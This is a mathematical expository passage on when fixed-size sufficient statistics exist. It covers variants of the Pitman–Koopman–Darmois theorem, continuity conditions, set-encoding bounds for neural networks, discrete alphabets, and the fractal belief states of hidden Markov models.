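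Cavalcante and Patriota stress that the standard factorisation theorem guarantees the split only almost everywhere. Requiring it at every sample is a real restriction, even when the densities are continuous and positive. Such densities fix the likelihood ratios at every sample, which is why Dudley considers the requirement reasonable, but they do not force those ratios to be a function of T at every sample.

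### A gap in the sample space

Dudley also gives an example in which everything is smooth and the family is exponential, but one number can replace two. Each observation falls in the interval (0, 1) with probability λ and in (2, 3) with probability 1 − λ. Its distance y from the left end of its interval has a density proportional to exp(θy), and both λ and θ are unknown. The likelihood depends on the number N of observations in the upper interval and on the sum S of the distances. The family has order 2.

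For two observations, x₁ + x₂ = S + 2N. Since S lies between 0 and 2, a total below 2 means N = 0, a total between 2 and 4 means N = 1, and a larger total means N = 2. For example, the observations 0.3 and 2.5 add up to 2.8, so N = 1 and S = 0.8. The sum alone is therefore sufficient, although by the theorem this would require a family of order 1.

With three observations, the sum is not sufficient. The samples 0.8, 0.9, 2.8 and 0.1, 2.2, 2.2 both add up to 4.5, but N is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Dudley points out that moving the intervals further apart makes the sum sufficient for any chosen sample size, and that using more intervals gives families of any order for which one number is sufficient at n = 2. If the intervals stay where they are, the statistic N + S/(1 + S) is sufficient at every sample size, because its whole part is N and its fractional part determines S. It is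 continuous because N changes only if an observation jumps across the gap.

The proof for one continuous number ends by showing that a certain function is constant near every point and concluding that it has the same value everywhere. This last step fails on two separate intervals, because a function can be 0 on one and 1 on the other. Moving the upper interval down to [1, 2) closes the gap, but then the densities and the statistic jump at 1. If the observations can take only isolated values, such as the letters of an alphabet, every function of them is continuous, so the continuity condition excludes nothing.

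### How far the conditions can be weakened

*A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) states that Pitman and Koopman assumed densities that are differentiable in both the observation and the parameter. The version that Dudley takes from Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen does not require differentiability in the parameter. When the sufficient statistic is a single continuous number, it does not require differentiability in the observation either.

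Derivatives matter more for larger summaries. A Lipschitz function never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its argument, so it can have kinks but not jumps or vertical slopes. In 1969, Denny gave a counterexample to a Lipschitz version of Dynkin's theorem, using a non-exponential family with a continuous minimal sufficient statistic that is not equivalent to the sorted sample. However, a statistic can take the same value on samples that differ by more than their order without consisting of fewer real numbers than the sample. The theorem's first case covers all continuous densities, so for two observations with positive densities on an interval, Denny's statistic cannot be a single continuous number that satisfies the factorisation everywhere.

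Hipp's theorem instead requires a one-number statistic to be locally Lipschitz, meaning Lipschitz near each sample. The theorem can then use the usual definition of sufficiency.

The coarea formula shows why requiring T to be locally Lipschitz excludes functions like Denny's from 1964. Over any region of the plane, the integral of T's steepness equals the total length of its level curves within the region, integrated over all levels. Suppose T were one-to-one outside a set E of zero area. The integral over E is zero, so almost every level curve has zero length inside E. Outside E, each level contains at most one point. Almost every level curve therefore has zero length, so T has zero steepness almost everywhere. A locally Lipschitz function with that property is constant, which contradicts T being one-to-one outside E.

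Hipp compares the result with Brown's 1964 theorem and with Denny's 1970 paper, *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces*. Denny's paper studies the equation g(x₁) + g(x₂) = h(f(x₁, x₂)), which also starts the proof for one number, but requires it to hold only almost everywhere. The sample space must still be connected, meaning that a path joins any two points.

*Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families* (Denny, 1972) proves a different kind of result for countable sample spaces, without assuming smoothness. If a family is not exponential and every distribution in it gives every value positive probability, then each sufficient statistic must determine the sample, up to order, on some infinite product set, which is a set where each observation varies freely over its own list of values. This limits which samples can share the same value of the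 statistic, but not how many real numbers make up the statistic.

### Which version fits a network

Most network layers multiply activations by weights, add the results and apply a simple function such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations are locally Lipschitz, as are the softmax and products used in attention and the usual normalisation step, which has a small constant in its denominator. Any chain of locally Lipschitz operations is also locally Lipschitz. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) makes the weaker point that networks with continuous activation functions can compute only continuous functions, and that essentially all popular activation functions are continuous. The exceptions are operations that choose or round, such as sending an input to whichever subnetwork scores highest.

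The smooth versions of the theorem are therefore the relevant ones for real-valued observations and unrounded activations. Hipp's version covers a summary of one value. Dudley's covers wider summaries but requires the factorisation to hold at every sample, and a network's continuity helps meet this requirement. Suppose a network computes its forecasts continuously from the summary, the correct forecasts vary continuously with the data, and the two agree for almost every sample. Then they agree for every sample, so two samples with the same summary must have the same correct forecasts. A function like Denny's does not avoid this, because no continuous map could decode it.

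The theorem forbids exact packing, but a continuous function can come close. Let s(x) be a staircase that equals the whole part of 100x, except that a ramp of width 0.000001 replaces each jump. A ReLU network can compute s exactly. For x and y between 0 and 1, define

T = (s(x) + y)/100.

With x = 0.2718 and y = 0.6435, T is 0.276435. Multiplying by 100 gives 27.6435, which shows x to two decimals and all of y. If x is uniformly distributed, it lands on a ramp about once in 10,000 samples. T is Lipschitz, with slopes up to 10,000. So a locally Lipschitz summary cannot be lossless, but the loss need not be large or frequent.

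In practice, finite precision limits this packing. Rounding T to four decimals gives 0.2764, which cuts y to 0.64. Noise of size 0.01 wipes out y entirely. Packing divides the available digits among more numbers but adds no digits, so packing arbitrary real numbers without loss needs unlimited precision. One common 16-bit format for network activations, bfloat16, keeps 8 significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits. Two numbers packed into one such activation get about one digit each.

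### Continuous encodings of sets

Research on networks that take sets as input ran into the same distinction between packing and dimension. The Deep Sets architecture of Zaheer and colleagues computes

f(X) = ρ(Σφ(x)),

where φ turns each element into a vector of N values and ρ maps the total to an output. The sufficient statistic ΣT(x) of an exponential family has exactly this form. Zaheer and colleagues showed that N = 1 is enough if the elements come from a countable list. Element number c contributes 4^(−c), so the base-4 digits of the total record which elements are present.

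Wagstaff and colleagues apply this code to greyscale images of 256 × 256 pixels. There are 2^(2^19) such images, so some get very large numbers. Including image number 2^(2^16) would change the total by one part in 4^(2^(2^16)), which no hardware could detect.

*On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) proves, however, that if φ and ρ must be continuous, representing every continuous function of up to M real numbers requires N ≥ M, and that N = M is enough. To see why N ≥ M is necessary, suppose ρ(Σφ(x)) always equals the maximum. Then two sets with the same total Σφ(x) have the same largest element. Removing it from both leaves smaller sets whose totals are again equal, and repeating the step shows that the original sets are identical. The total is therefore a continuous one-to-one code for M numbers, which is impossible with fewer than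 M values.

But for uniform data the maximum alone is a sufficient statistic, so a device that compares each new observation with the largest so far needs to store only one value. The requirement of M values comes from combining the observations by addition, so a bound for one architecture need not apply to another, even when both have continuous layers.

The requirement also disappears if an approximate maximum is enough. With N = 1, the formula (1/a) log Σexp(ax) exceeds the maximum of M numbers by at most (log M)/a. For 100 numbers and a = 1,000, the error is below 0.005.

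For other functions, approximation is no easier. For every M, Wagstaff and colleagues construct a function of M numbers for which any continuous sum encoding with fewer than M values has a worst-case error no better than that of a constant guess. For M = 2, the function is, up to a constant factor, the distance between two numbers in [−1, 1]. If N = 1, the intermediate value theorem implies that φ equals the average of φ(−1) and φ(1) at some point t. The pairs (−1, 1) and (t, t) then have the same encoding, but their distances are 2 and 0. Any decoder must give both pairs the same answer, so it is off by at least 1 on one of them, while a decoder that always answers 1 is never off by more than 1.

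Typical errors can be much smaller than the worst case. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained such networks to predict the median of a set. The error fell as N grew, then levelled off at a value of N that rose roughly in proportion to the set size but stayed below it. They attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median for the kinds of data seen in training, which does not require a one-to-one code.

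*Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) extends these bounds to sets of n points with d coordinates each. If one fixed encoding must work for every continuous target, it needs at least nd values. This case is closest to sufficiency for Cauchy data, where the likelihood determines the whole sample. If the encoding can be chosen for a single real-valued target, Deep Sets still needs at least d(n − 1) values in the worst case.

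Sved and colleagues also consider encoders that process pairs of elements before adding, which makes them more like attention. For these encoders, the proven minimum grows only as the square root of nd. For 10,001 real numbers, it is 51 values, while the smallest number known to be enough is 10,001. If the encoder takes all n elements at once, a single value is enough, because the encoder can compute the answer before pooling.

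Even with enough values, a sum encoding can be fragile or lossy. The construction for N = M uses sums of powers. The pairs (−0.001, 0.001) and (0, 0) have the same sum, and their sums of squares differ by only 0.000002. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks for Sets* (2025) describes bi-Lipschitz encodings, including one that sorts random projections of the elements. These are sturdier because the distance between two codes is always at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the sets.

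The same paper reports that sum encodings with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, are not one-to-one on sets of real numbers. A ReLU network φ of any finite width is linear on some interval, so raising one observation and lowering another by the same amount within that interval leaves Σφ(x) unchanged. For the same reason, such a network cannot compute the sum of squares exactly, so it can only approximate the sufficient statistic of normal data with unknown variance. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem does not explain this failure, because the normal family is exponential and two values are enough for it. An activation function that squares its input would let the network compute the sum of squares exactly.

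## Finite alphabets and finite sets of hypotheses

Networks that predict text take as input tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The smooth versions of the theorem do not cover tokens, because they concern real-valued observations. This hardly matters for independent tokens, since almost every family of distributions on a finite alphabet is exponential and so has a summary of fixed length. Real-valued data, even Cauchy data, also have such a summary if only finitely many distributions could have produced them.

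### Counting symbols

Suppose each observation is one of k symbols, and symbol j has probability pⱼ(θ). If symbol j occurs Nⱼ times in n independent observations, the likelihood is

p₁(θ)^N₁ · p₂(θ)^N₂ · … · pₖ(θ)^Nₖ.

The counts are therefore sufficient, however complicated the dependence on θ is. They add up to n, so any k − 1 of them determine the last. If all the probabilities are positive, one observation x has probability

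p(x; θ) = exp(Σ log(pⱼ(θ)/pₖ(θ)) · 1[x = j] + log pₖ(θ)),

where the sum runs over j = 1, …, k − 1, and 1[x = j] equals 1 if x is symbol j and 0 otherwise. This is an exponential family of order at most k − 1. The span of the log-likelihood ratios leads to the same bound. Functions on a set of k points form a space of dimension k, and the constants take up one of those dimensions.

Rounding therefore turns Cauchy data into exponential-family data. If an instrument records only whether each observation is below 0, between 0 and 4, or above 4, two counts are sufficient for the location at every sample size. If a computer stores each observation in a 16-bit format, there are at most 65,536 possible values, so the order is at most 65,535. This bound doesn't help with a sample of 10,000 observations, because the sample itself contains fewer than 65,535 numbers.

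The order can also be far below k − 1. Cavalcante and Patriota give an example with four symbols, whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1 − θ)/3 and 2(1 − θ)/3. The second symbol is always twice as likely as the first, and the fourth twice as likely as the third, so only the total number of observations of the first two symbols carries information about θ. The order is therefore 1.

Vuursteen uses two dice in *Statistical Inference* to show that whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model. If both dice have the same, completely unknown distribution over the six faces, their sum is not sufficient. The rolls (1, 3) and (2, 2) both sum to 4, but their likelihoods are p₁p₃ and p₂². This family has order 5. If the probability of face j were known to be proportional to exp(ηj), with only η unknown, the sum would be sufficient and the order would be 1.

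A family in which some symbols have probability zero for some values of θ is not exponential, but the counts are still sufficient. Lauritzen (1974), in *General Exponential Models for Discrete Observations*, defines a wider class that includes such cases. The probability of x is v(x)ξ(t(x)), where v is fixed, t is the statistic, and ξ is the unknown. The function ξ must satisfy

ξ(s ∗ t) = ξ(s)ξ(t),

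where ∗ is any way of combining two statistics in which neither order nor grouping matters. If ∗ is addition, this gives the usual exponential families together with some limiting cases, such as a coin that never lands heads. If ∗ is the maximum, ξ can be a constant times the function that equals 1 up to θ and 0 beyond it, with the sample size recorded alongside. That gives the uniform distribution on 1, …, θ.

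Any obstacle for a network that reads tokens from a finite vocabulary must therefore come from dependence between the tokens, so the argument about networks needs an example in which the tokens are dependent.

### Values and bits

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the list of counts has 49,999 free values. That number never grows, but it may well exceed the network's width. A network of width 4,096 cannot give each count its own entry, but it could pack several counts into one entry, as in the digit-packing example, if its activations were precise enough.

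In n tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads can take n + 1 values. Each value gives a different likelihood curve, so a lossless summary must distinguish all of them, which takes about log₂(n + 1) bits. That is 10 bits for a thousand tosses and 20 for a million, far fewer than the thousand or million bits in the full sequence, but no fixed number of bits is enough for every n. A running count in bfloat16 gets stuck at 256 because 257 needs nine significant bits, one more than the format keeps, and is rounded back to 256.

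For n tokens drawn from k symbols, the number of possible lists of counts is the binomial coefficient "n + k − 1 choose k − 1". With 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying one list takes about 7,100 bits, compared with 15,600 for the tokens in order. The network's 4,096 activations, at 16 bits each, hold 65,536 bits. There are about twelve times as many counts as activations, but the counts would take up only about a ninth of the available bits. Most of them are zero, since 1,000 tokens can include at most 1,000 different symbols.

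### A finite list of candidates

Now let the observations be anything at all, but suppose that one of only m known distributions produced them. Call their densities f₀, …, fₘ₋₁, and suppose that all are positive on the same set. For each j from 1 to m − 1, keep the running total

Lⱼ = Σ log(fⱼ(xᵢ)/f₀(xᵢ)).

The likelihood of candidate j is exp(Lⱼ) times the likelihood of candidate 0. The m − 1 totals are therefore sufficient at every sample size, whatever the densities are. In the notation for exponential families, f₀ is h, the log ratios are the components of T, and η for candidate j has a 1 in entry j and 0 in all the others.

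*Sufficiency and Estimation* notes that with two candidates, a single likelihood ratio is sufficient. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* includes an exercise to show that with m candidates, the m − 1 likelihood ratios of the others to candidate 0 are minimal sufficient, provided only that candidate 0 can produce everything the others can. A ratio may then be zero, so one multiplies the ratios instead of adding their logarithms. For example, if candidate 0 is uniform between 0 and 6 and candidate 1 is uniform between 0 and 4, an observation of 5 makes the product zero, and it remains zero after any further observations.

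Cauchy data, the standard example of data that resist compression, become easy to summarise if the location is known to be either 0 or 1. An observation x multiplies the odds in favour of 1 by

(1 + x²)/(1 + (x − 1)²).

For the sample 1, 2, 6 the factors are 2, 5/2 and 37/26, and their product is about 7.1. For 0, 4, 5 the product is 1.3. Starting from even odds each time, the probability of location 1 becomes 88% with the first sample and 57% with the second. One running total is enough even for a million observations. This agrees with the theorem because the two distributions form an exponential family of order 1, although the family of all Cauchy locations is not exponential.

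When the candidate locations are 0 and 1, the observations 0 and −2 are interchangeable because both halve the odds of location 1 against location 0. They are no longer interchangeable when a third candidate is added at 2, because an observation of 0 multiplies the odds of location 2 against location 0 by 1/5, while −2 multiplies them by 5/17. A second running total is then needed to track these odds.

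Each additional location adds one dimension, as the theorem's proof showed, so the order for m locations is exactly m − 1. For example, a grid from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.01 has 2,001 locations and requires 2,000 totals.

For a fixed sample size, however, adding candidates eventually stops making a difference. The polynomial in the Cauchy likelihood has degree 2n, so its values at 2n + 1 locations determine it. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* uses the locations 0, 1, …, 2n to recover the whole sample apart from its order. With three observations, seven candidates are enough, and storing the three observations is then simpler than storing the six totals.

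With an alphabet of k symbols and m candidate distributions, the order is at most the smaller of k − 1 and m − 1. If there are eleven candidate distributions over 50,000 tokens, ten running totals replace the 49,999 counts. *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* represents the posterior as a list with one entry per hypothesis, which makes it easy to see why having few hypotheses keeps the order low. A transformer that must identify one of a finite list of training tasks benefits from this bound if each task generates its symbols independently.

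Even with a finite list of candidates, the number of bits needed can grow with the amount of data. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the total change in the log odds is the number of heads minus the number of tails, times log 2. After n tosses this total can take n + 1 values, the same number as when the bias could be anything between 0 and 1. With Cauchy data the total can take any value in an interval, so no finite number of bits can store it exactly.

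### Infinite alphabets

If the observations are whole numbers with no upper limit, there are infinitely many counts to keep. Lauritzen shows that for a completely unknown distribution on a countable set, the sufficient reduction is the frequency table, which records how often each value has occurred. After n observations the table has at most n non-zero entries, but that number can grow without limit as n increases.

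Some families on the whole numbers, such as the Poisson, are exponential, but others are not. One that is not has probabilities proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²) for x = 0, 1, 2, …, which is the Cauchy curve sampled at whole numbers. Its log-likelihood ratios for different θ are still linearly independent. Near infinity they are analytic functions of 1/x, so a combination that is constant at every whole number is constant everywhere, and the argument for ordinary Cauchy data rules that out. The family's order is therefore infinite.

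One real number is nevertheless sufficient for this family, and for every other family on the whole numbers. Erling Andersen gave an example in a 1970 paper, *Sufficiency and Exponential Families for Discrete Sample Spaces*:

T = Σ 1/(1 + πxᵢ).

For whole numbers, T determines the sample up to order. Suppose two samples of size n have the same T. Replacing π with a variable z in both sums and subtracting one from the other gives a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in z with integer coefficients. This polynomial is zero at z = π. Since π is transcendental, it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so the numerator is zero for every z and the two sums are always equal. The term 1/(1 + zx) becomes infinite at z = −1/x, so each positive x must occur equally often in both samples. Since the samples have the same size, they also contain the same number of zeros.

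The sample 1, 2, 6 has T ≈ 0.4291, and 0, 4, 5 has T ≈ 1.1336. Vuursteen proves that any statistic with a measurable inverse is sufficient, because it loses no information. Here the inverse recovers the sorted sample, which is sufficient for independent draws. T is also a sum with one term per observation, as in an exponential family. It resembles the base-4 code that Zaheer and colleagues used for sets, but it also works when values repeat. In the base-4 code, four copies of one element give the same total as a single copy of the element before it.

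In an exponential family of order 1, the log-likelihood ratio is a linear function of the total, so a small error in the total changes the ratio only slightly. With Andersen's statistic, a small error in the total can change the ratio a lot. For example, the samples (300, 600) and (400, 400) have totals of about 0.0015901 and 0.0015903, which round to the same number in bfloat16.

Every function on a set of isolated points is continuous, so Andersen replaced continuity with a condition modelled on the intermediate value theorem. The values of the statistic T must be ordered. Suppose that changing one observation from x to x′, with the others fixed, moves T from t to t′. Then T must take each of its possible values between t and t′ at some value of that observation between x and x′. If a family with fixed support has a sufficient statistic of this kind, it is an exponential family of order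 1.

The sum of Poisson counts meets the condition. For example, raising one observation from 3 to 5 raises the sum by 2, and an observation of 4 gives the value in between. The statistic with π does not meet it. That statistic is about 0.2756 for the sample (1, 9), 0.2723 for (1, 10) and 0.2746 for (2, 2). The value for (2, 2) lies between the other two, but no whole number between 9 and 10 could produce it.

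An earlier attempt, *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960), allows both the observations and the parameter to be discrete. It replaces derivatives with changes of any size between permitted values, but still needs a "solubility condition". Andersen's statistic shows that some extra condition is needed. Wentworth's generalisations avoid the issue by assuming continuous variables.

Denny's 1972 theorem puts no condition on the statistic beyond sufficiency. If a family is not exponential, there is a single infinite product set on which every sufficient statistic is one-to-one, up to reordering. The theorem is vacuous for strictly positive families on a finite alphabet, because all such families are exponential.

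Denny's result rules out very coarse summaries. For example, no sufficient statistic for the Cauchy curve at whole numbers can take only finitely many values, even for samples of a fixed size. But some exponential families have the same property. If up to nine Poisson observations are all powers of ten, the digits of their sum give the number of times each power occurred. The sum is therefore one-to-one, up to reordering, on an infinite product set, although the Poisson family has order 1.

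## Belief states of a known hidden Markov model

For independent tokens, counts are enough because the order of the tokens carries no information. In a hidden Markov model the order matters, and two histories with the same counts can lead to different forecasts. An observer who knows the model can still replace the past with a list of fixed length, which depends on the number of hidden states, not on the number of belief states.

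### The belief state and its update

A hidden Markov model has m hidden states and a finite alphabet. At each step it emits one symbol and moves to a hidden state, possibly the same one. Each symbol x has a matrix Tₓ whose (i, j) entry is the probability that a model in state i emits x and moves to state j. The observer knows the matrices and sees every symbol, but never sees the hidden state.

The belief state is a row η of m probabilities. After symbol x it becomes

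η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of x under the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new entries add up to one. The probability that the next symbols are x, y and z is ηTₓT_yT_z**1**, and longer continuations work the same way, so the belief fixes the forecast of the entire future. Since its m entries add up to one, m − 1 of them determine the last. The belief is therefore m − 1 numbers after ten symbols and m − 1 numbers after ten million. If the hidden state never changes, this is the posterior over a finite list of candidates, which m − 1 running totals determine.

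A process with long memory may need only a few belief states. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Even process, which has two hidden states and always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s. No fixed number of recent symbols is enough to predict it, because the last 0 can be arbitrarily far back. But once a 0 has appeared, the observer only has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

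### A model with two regimes

Suppose a hidden regime, 0 or 1, flips with probability 1/5 after each symbol. Symbol 1 has probability 1/10 in regime 0 and 9/10 in regime 1. Let b, initially 0.5, be the probability that regime 0 will emit the next symbol. If the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of regime 0 to 0.1, and the possible flip then raises it to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. A second 1 lowers b to about 0.223. If a 0 follows the first 1 instead, b rises to about 0.656. The sequence 0, 1 has the same symbol counts as 1, 0 but gives a b of about 0.344.

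In this model every history leads to a different belief. The flips keep b between 0.2 and 0.8 after the first symbol, so the odds between the regimes never exceed 4 to 1. Each symbol multiplies or divides the odds by 9. The latest symbol therefore outweighs everything before it, and b is below one half exactly when that symbol was a 1. If b = 0.656, for example, the last symbol was a 0. Undoing that update gives 0.26, so the symbol before it was a 1, and undoing that update gives 0.5, the starting point.

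So the number of belief states has no limit, and the belief determines the complete history, just as the likelihood of Cauchy data determines the complete sample apart from its order. Yet the belief is a single real number, so infinitely many belief states do not necessarily require an ever-longer list of real values.

The history is stored in ever finer digits of b, but a forecaster never has to decode it, so the model also does not rely on the kind of packing that makes interleaved digits useless in practice. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.9 − 0.8b, so an error of 0.001 in b changes the forecast by only 0.0008.

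### How repeated updates produce a fractal

A long run of 1s lowers b towards 0.218, and a long run of 0s raises it towards 0.782. Updating on a 1 maps the range between these limits to the interval from 0.218 to 0.371, and updating on a 0 maps it to the interval from 0.629 to 0.782. After the first symbol, no belief can lie in the gap between these two intervals. A second update turns each interval into two shorter ones. After two 1s, b lies between 0.218 and 0.237, and after a 0 and then a 1, it lies between 0.295 and 0.371. Each further symbol opens new gaps inside the remaining intervals. The set that remains in the limit is a fractal like the Cantor set, which is formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

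With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal probabilities. The standard example is the Mess3 process. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) defines it by two parameters, x and α. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. The new state emits its own symbol, a, b or c, with probability α and each of the others with probability (1 − α)/2. The paper uses x = 0.05 and α = 0.85.

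Starting from the centre, an *a* moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second *a* moves it to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a *b* after the first *a* moves it to about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Updating every belief in the triangle on an *a* shrinks the triangle into a smaller, distorted one near the first corner, and the other two symbols do the same at their corners. The set of long-run beliefs therefore consists of three shrunken copies of itself, each of which consists of three smaller copies, and so on. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) plotted this fractal in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and found an image of it in the activations of a trained transformer. The whole fractal lies in the triangle, so two coordinates are enough to locate any point in it.

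### Four ways to measure a set of beliefs

The number of belief states does not determine how many dimensions they occupy. Shai and colleagues also studied a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. It has five hidden states and only 36 belief states, but these spread over four dimensions. The two-regime model has infinitely many belief states in one dimension.

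The belief dimension counts the coordinates of the smooth space in which the beliefs lie, where nearby points give similar forecasts. One could instead number the 36 beliefs of RRXOR and store only the label, but the belief dimension does not count such labels.

According to *The entropy rate of the binary symmetric channel*, the beliefs have a unique stationary distribution if the hidden chain is ergodic and every hidden state can emit every symbol. The entropy of this distribution, which is the average number of bits needed to specify which belief has occurred, can be finite even with infinitely many beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, describe a model with two hidden states and two symbols, a square and a triangle. A square always resets the belief to the same value, so the belief depends only on how many triangles have appeared since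 the last square. Each number of triangles gives a different belief, but long runs of triangles are so rare that the entropy is finite.

In the two-regime model the entropy is infinite, because the belief holds the entire infinite past. Information dimension describes how it diverges. Divide the space of beliefs into cells of side ε, and let H(ε) be the entropy of the cell that contains the current belief. For small ε,

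H(ε) ≈ d · log₂(1/ε),

and d is the information dimension. Box-counting dimension uses the logarithm of the number of occupied cells instead of H(ε), and so gives rare beliefs the same weight as common ones. For the middle-thirds Cantor set, each step divides ε by three and doubles the number of occupied cells, so the box-counting dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

| Process | Number of belief states | Belief dimension | Information dimension | Entropy of beliefs |
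| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRXOR | 36 | 4 | 0 | finite |
| Model with a reset symbol | infinite, one per whole number | 1 | 0 | finite |
| Two regimes | uncountably infinite | 1 | about 0.36 | infinite |
| Mess3 with x = 0.11, α = 0.79 | uncountably infinite | 2 | between 0 and 2 | infinite |

"Uncountably infinite" refers to the beliefs after infinitely long histories. Finite histories can reach only countably many beliefs, but the limits of those beliefs fill out the fractal.

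All four quantities can mislead if the model has redundant hidden states. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, construct a model with two hidden states whose beliefs form a Cantor set, although the visible process is a fair coin. Each new symbol changes the probabilities of the hidden states but doesn't change any forecast, so a predictor needs no memory. Unless different beliefs give different forecasts, then, a fractal set of beliefs does not show that prediction is demanding. Jurgens and Crutchfield's sufficient check is that no two beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities. The two-regime model passes because 0.9 − 0.8b is different for every b.

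### Information dimension and the growth of memory

Jurgens and Crutchfield use the term "statistical complexity dimension" for the information dimension of the minimal set of beliefs, and treat it as a measure of how fast memory grows with resolution. If a finite-state approximation tracks only the cell that contains the belief, each halving of ε adds d bits to the entropy of its states. In the two-regime model this is 0.36 bits, or about 1.2 bits for every extra decimal digit of b. This rate applies in the limit of small ε and does not give the size of the approximation's forecast errors.

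Jurgens and Crutchfield calculate d from two rates, which avoids having to count cells on a fractal. Let h be the entropy rate, the average number of bits of surprise per symbol for an observer with the correct beliefs. After n symbols there are about 2^(hn) typical histories. If each update multiplies small differences in belief by 2^(−r) on average, these histories divide the set of beliefs into about 2^(hn) pieces of size 2^(−rn). Identifying a piece takes hn bits at resolution ε = 2^(−rn), so the information dimension is h/r if the pieces do not overlap. The rate −r is a Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast nearby paths of a dynamical system approach or separate.

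In the two-regime model, the slope of each update is 0.054/p², where p is the probability of the symbol that appeared. Averaging the negative base-2 logarithm of this slope gives r = log₂(1/0.054) − 2h. Here h is about 0.883 bits and r is about 2.44, so d ≈ 0.36. A typical update shrinks a difference in b by a factor of more than five.

With three hidden states there are two rates of shrinking, r₁ ≤ r₂. If h is less than r₁, the estimate is h/r₁. Otherwise the estimate is 1 + (h − r₁)/r₂, capped at 2. Jurgens and Crutchfield test the estimate on a model whose beliefs form the Sierpinski triangle, a triangle with its middle quarter removed at every scale. There h is log₂ 3 and both rates are 1, so the estimate is log₂ 3 (about 1.585), which matches the triangle's known dimension.

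### When the estimate is only an upper bound

The calculation counts every typical history as a separate piece, so it counts a region of beliefs more than once if different histories lead there. *Typical absolute continuity for classes of dynamically defined measures* (Bárány, Simon and colleagues, 2021) summarises the results for beliefs on a line. The ratio h/r equals the dimension when the updates satisfy the open set condition, which means that some open region contains its images under the different symbols and those images do not overlap. Without this condition, the ratio is in general only an upper bound.

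The two-regime model satisfies the condition because the last symbol always determines whether b is above or below 0.5. If symbol 1 instead had probability 1/2 in both regimes, the symbols would carry no information about the regime. The belief b would stay at 0.5, so the true dimension would be zero. But h would be 1 bit, and the flips would multiply differences in belief by 0.6 at each step, so the ratio would be about 1.36, which exceeds the line's dimension of 1.

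In Mess3, overlap similarly depends on whether earlier evidence can outweigh the last symbol. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, earlier symbols can raise the odds of one hidden state over another to about 16 to 1 before the next symbol appears, and that symbol changes the odds by a factor of only about 11. After a long run of b's followed by a single a, the second state is still more probable than the first, at about 0.57 to 0.40. The regions for different last symbols therefore overlap. With x = 0.11 and α = 0.79, the last symbol always outweighs the earlier evidence, and Jurgens and Crutchfield find no overlap.

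The worst case for the estimate is α = 1/3, where every hidden state emits every symbol equally often. All three updates are then identical and the belief stays at the centre of the triangle, yet for x below 0.15 the estimate is 2, the largest possible value. Very close to α = 1/3, the true dimension can be near 2, even though all the beliefs lie in a tiny patch around the centre and give nearly the same forecasts. A predictor that always used the central belief would do almost as well as an exact one, so a high information dimension does not imply that approximation makes forecasts much less accurate.

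*Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* proposes correcting for overlap by subtracting the ambiguity rate from h. The ambiguity rate is the rate at which the beliefs lose information about the past because different histories merge, so the difference is the rate at which they gain lasting information. In the two-regime model, no histories merge, so the correction is zero. In the uninformative version of that model, all incoming information is lost, so the corrected dimension is zero.

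For overlapping updates, Bárány and colleagues prove that the dimension still equals the smaller of 1 and h/r for almost every parameter value, in families that satisfy a further condition on how the overlaps change with the parameter. When h/r exceeds 1 in such a family, the beliefs almost always have an ordinary probability density on the line. This case includes the beliefs of some noisy two-state chains, so a chain can have infinitely many beliefs that do not form a fractal.

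### Prediction without hidden states

The belief dimension can be far smaller than the number of hidden states, and it can be finite even if no hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates the process. It can be found from the rank of an infinite table called a Hankel matrix, which has one row for every past u and one column for every future v. Each entry is the probability p(uv) of seeing u and then v. The rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows.

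In a model with m hidden states, every entry is the product of a row of m numbers that depends only on u and a column of m numbers that depends only on v, so the rank is at most m. *Generic identification of binary-valued hidden Markov processes* (2011) notes that independent symbols give rank 1, and that if a bound on the rank of a process is known, finitely many probabilities determine the entire process.

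Conversely, suppose the rank is r. Then there are r futures whose probabilities, given the past, determine the probability of every other future by fixed linear formulas. One of them can be the empty future, whose probability is always 1, so r − 1 numbers remain. To update them after symbol x, a predictor computes the probability of x followed by each chosen future and divides it by the probability of x. Both probabilities are linear functions of the numbers it already has. The resulting list is the predictive vector.

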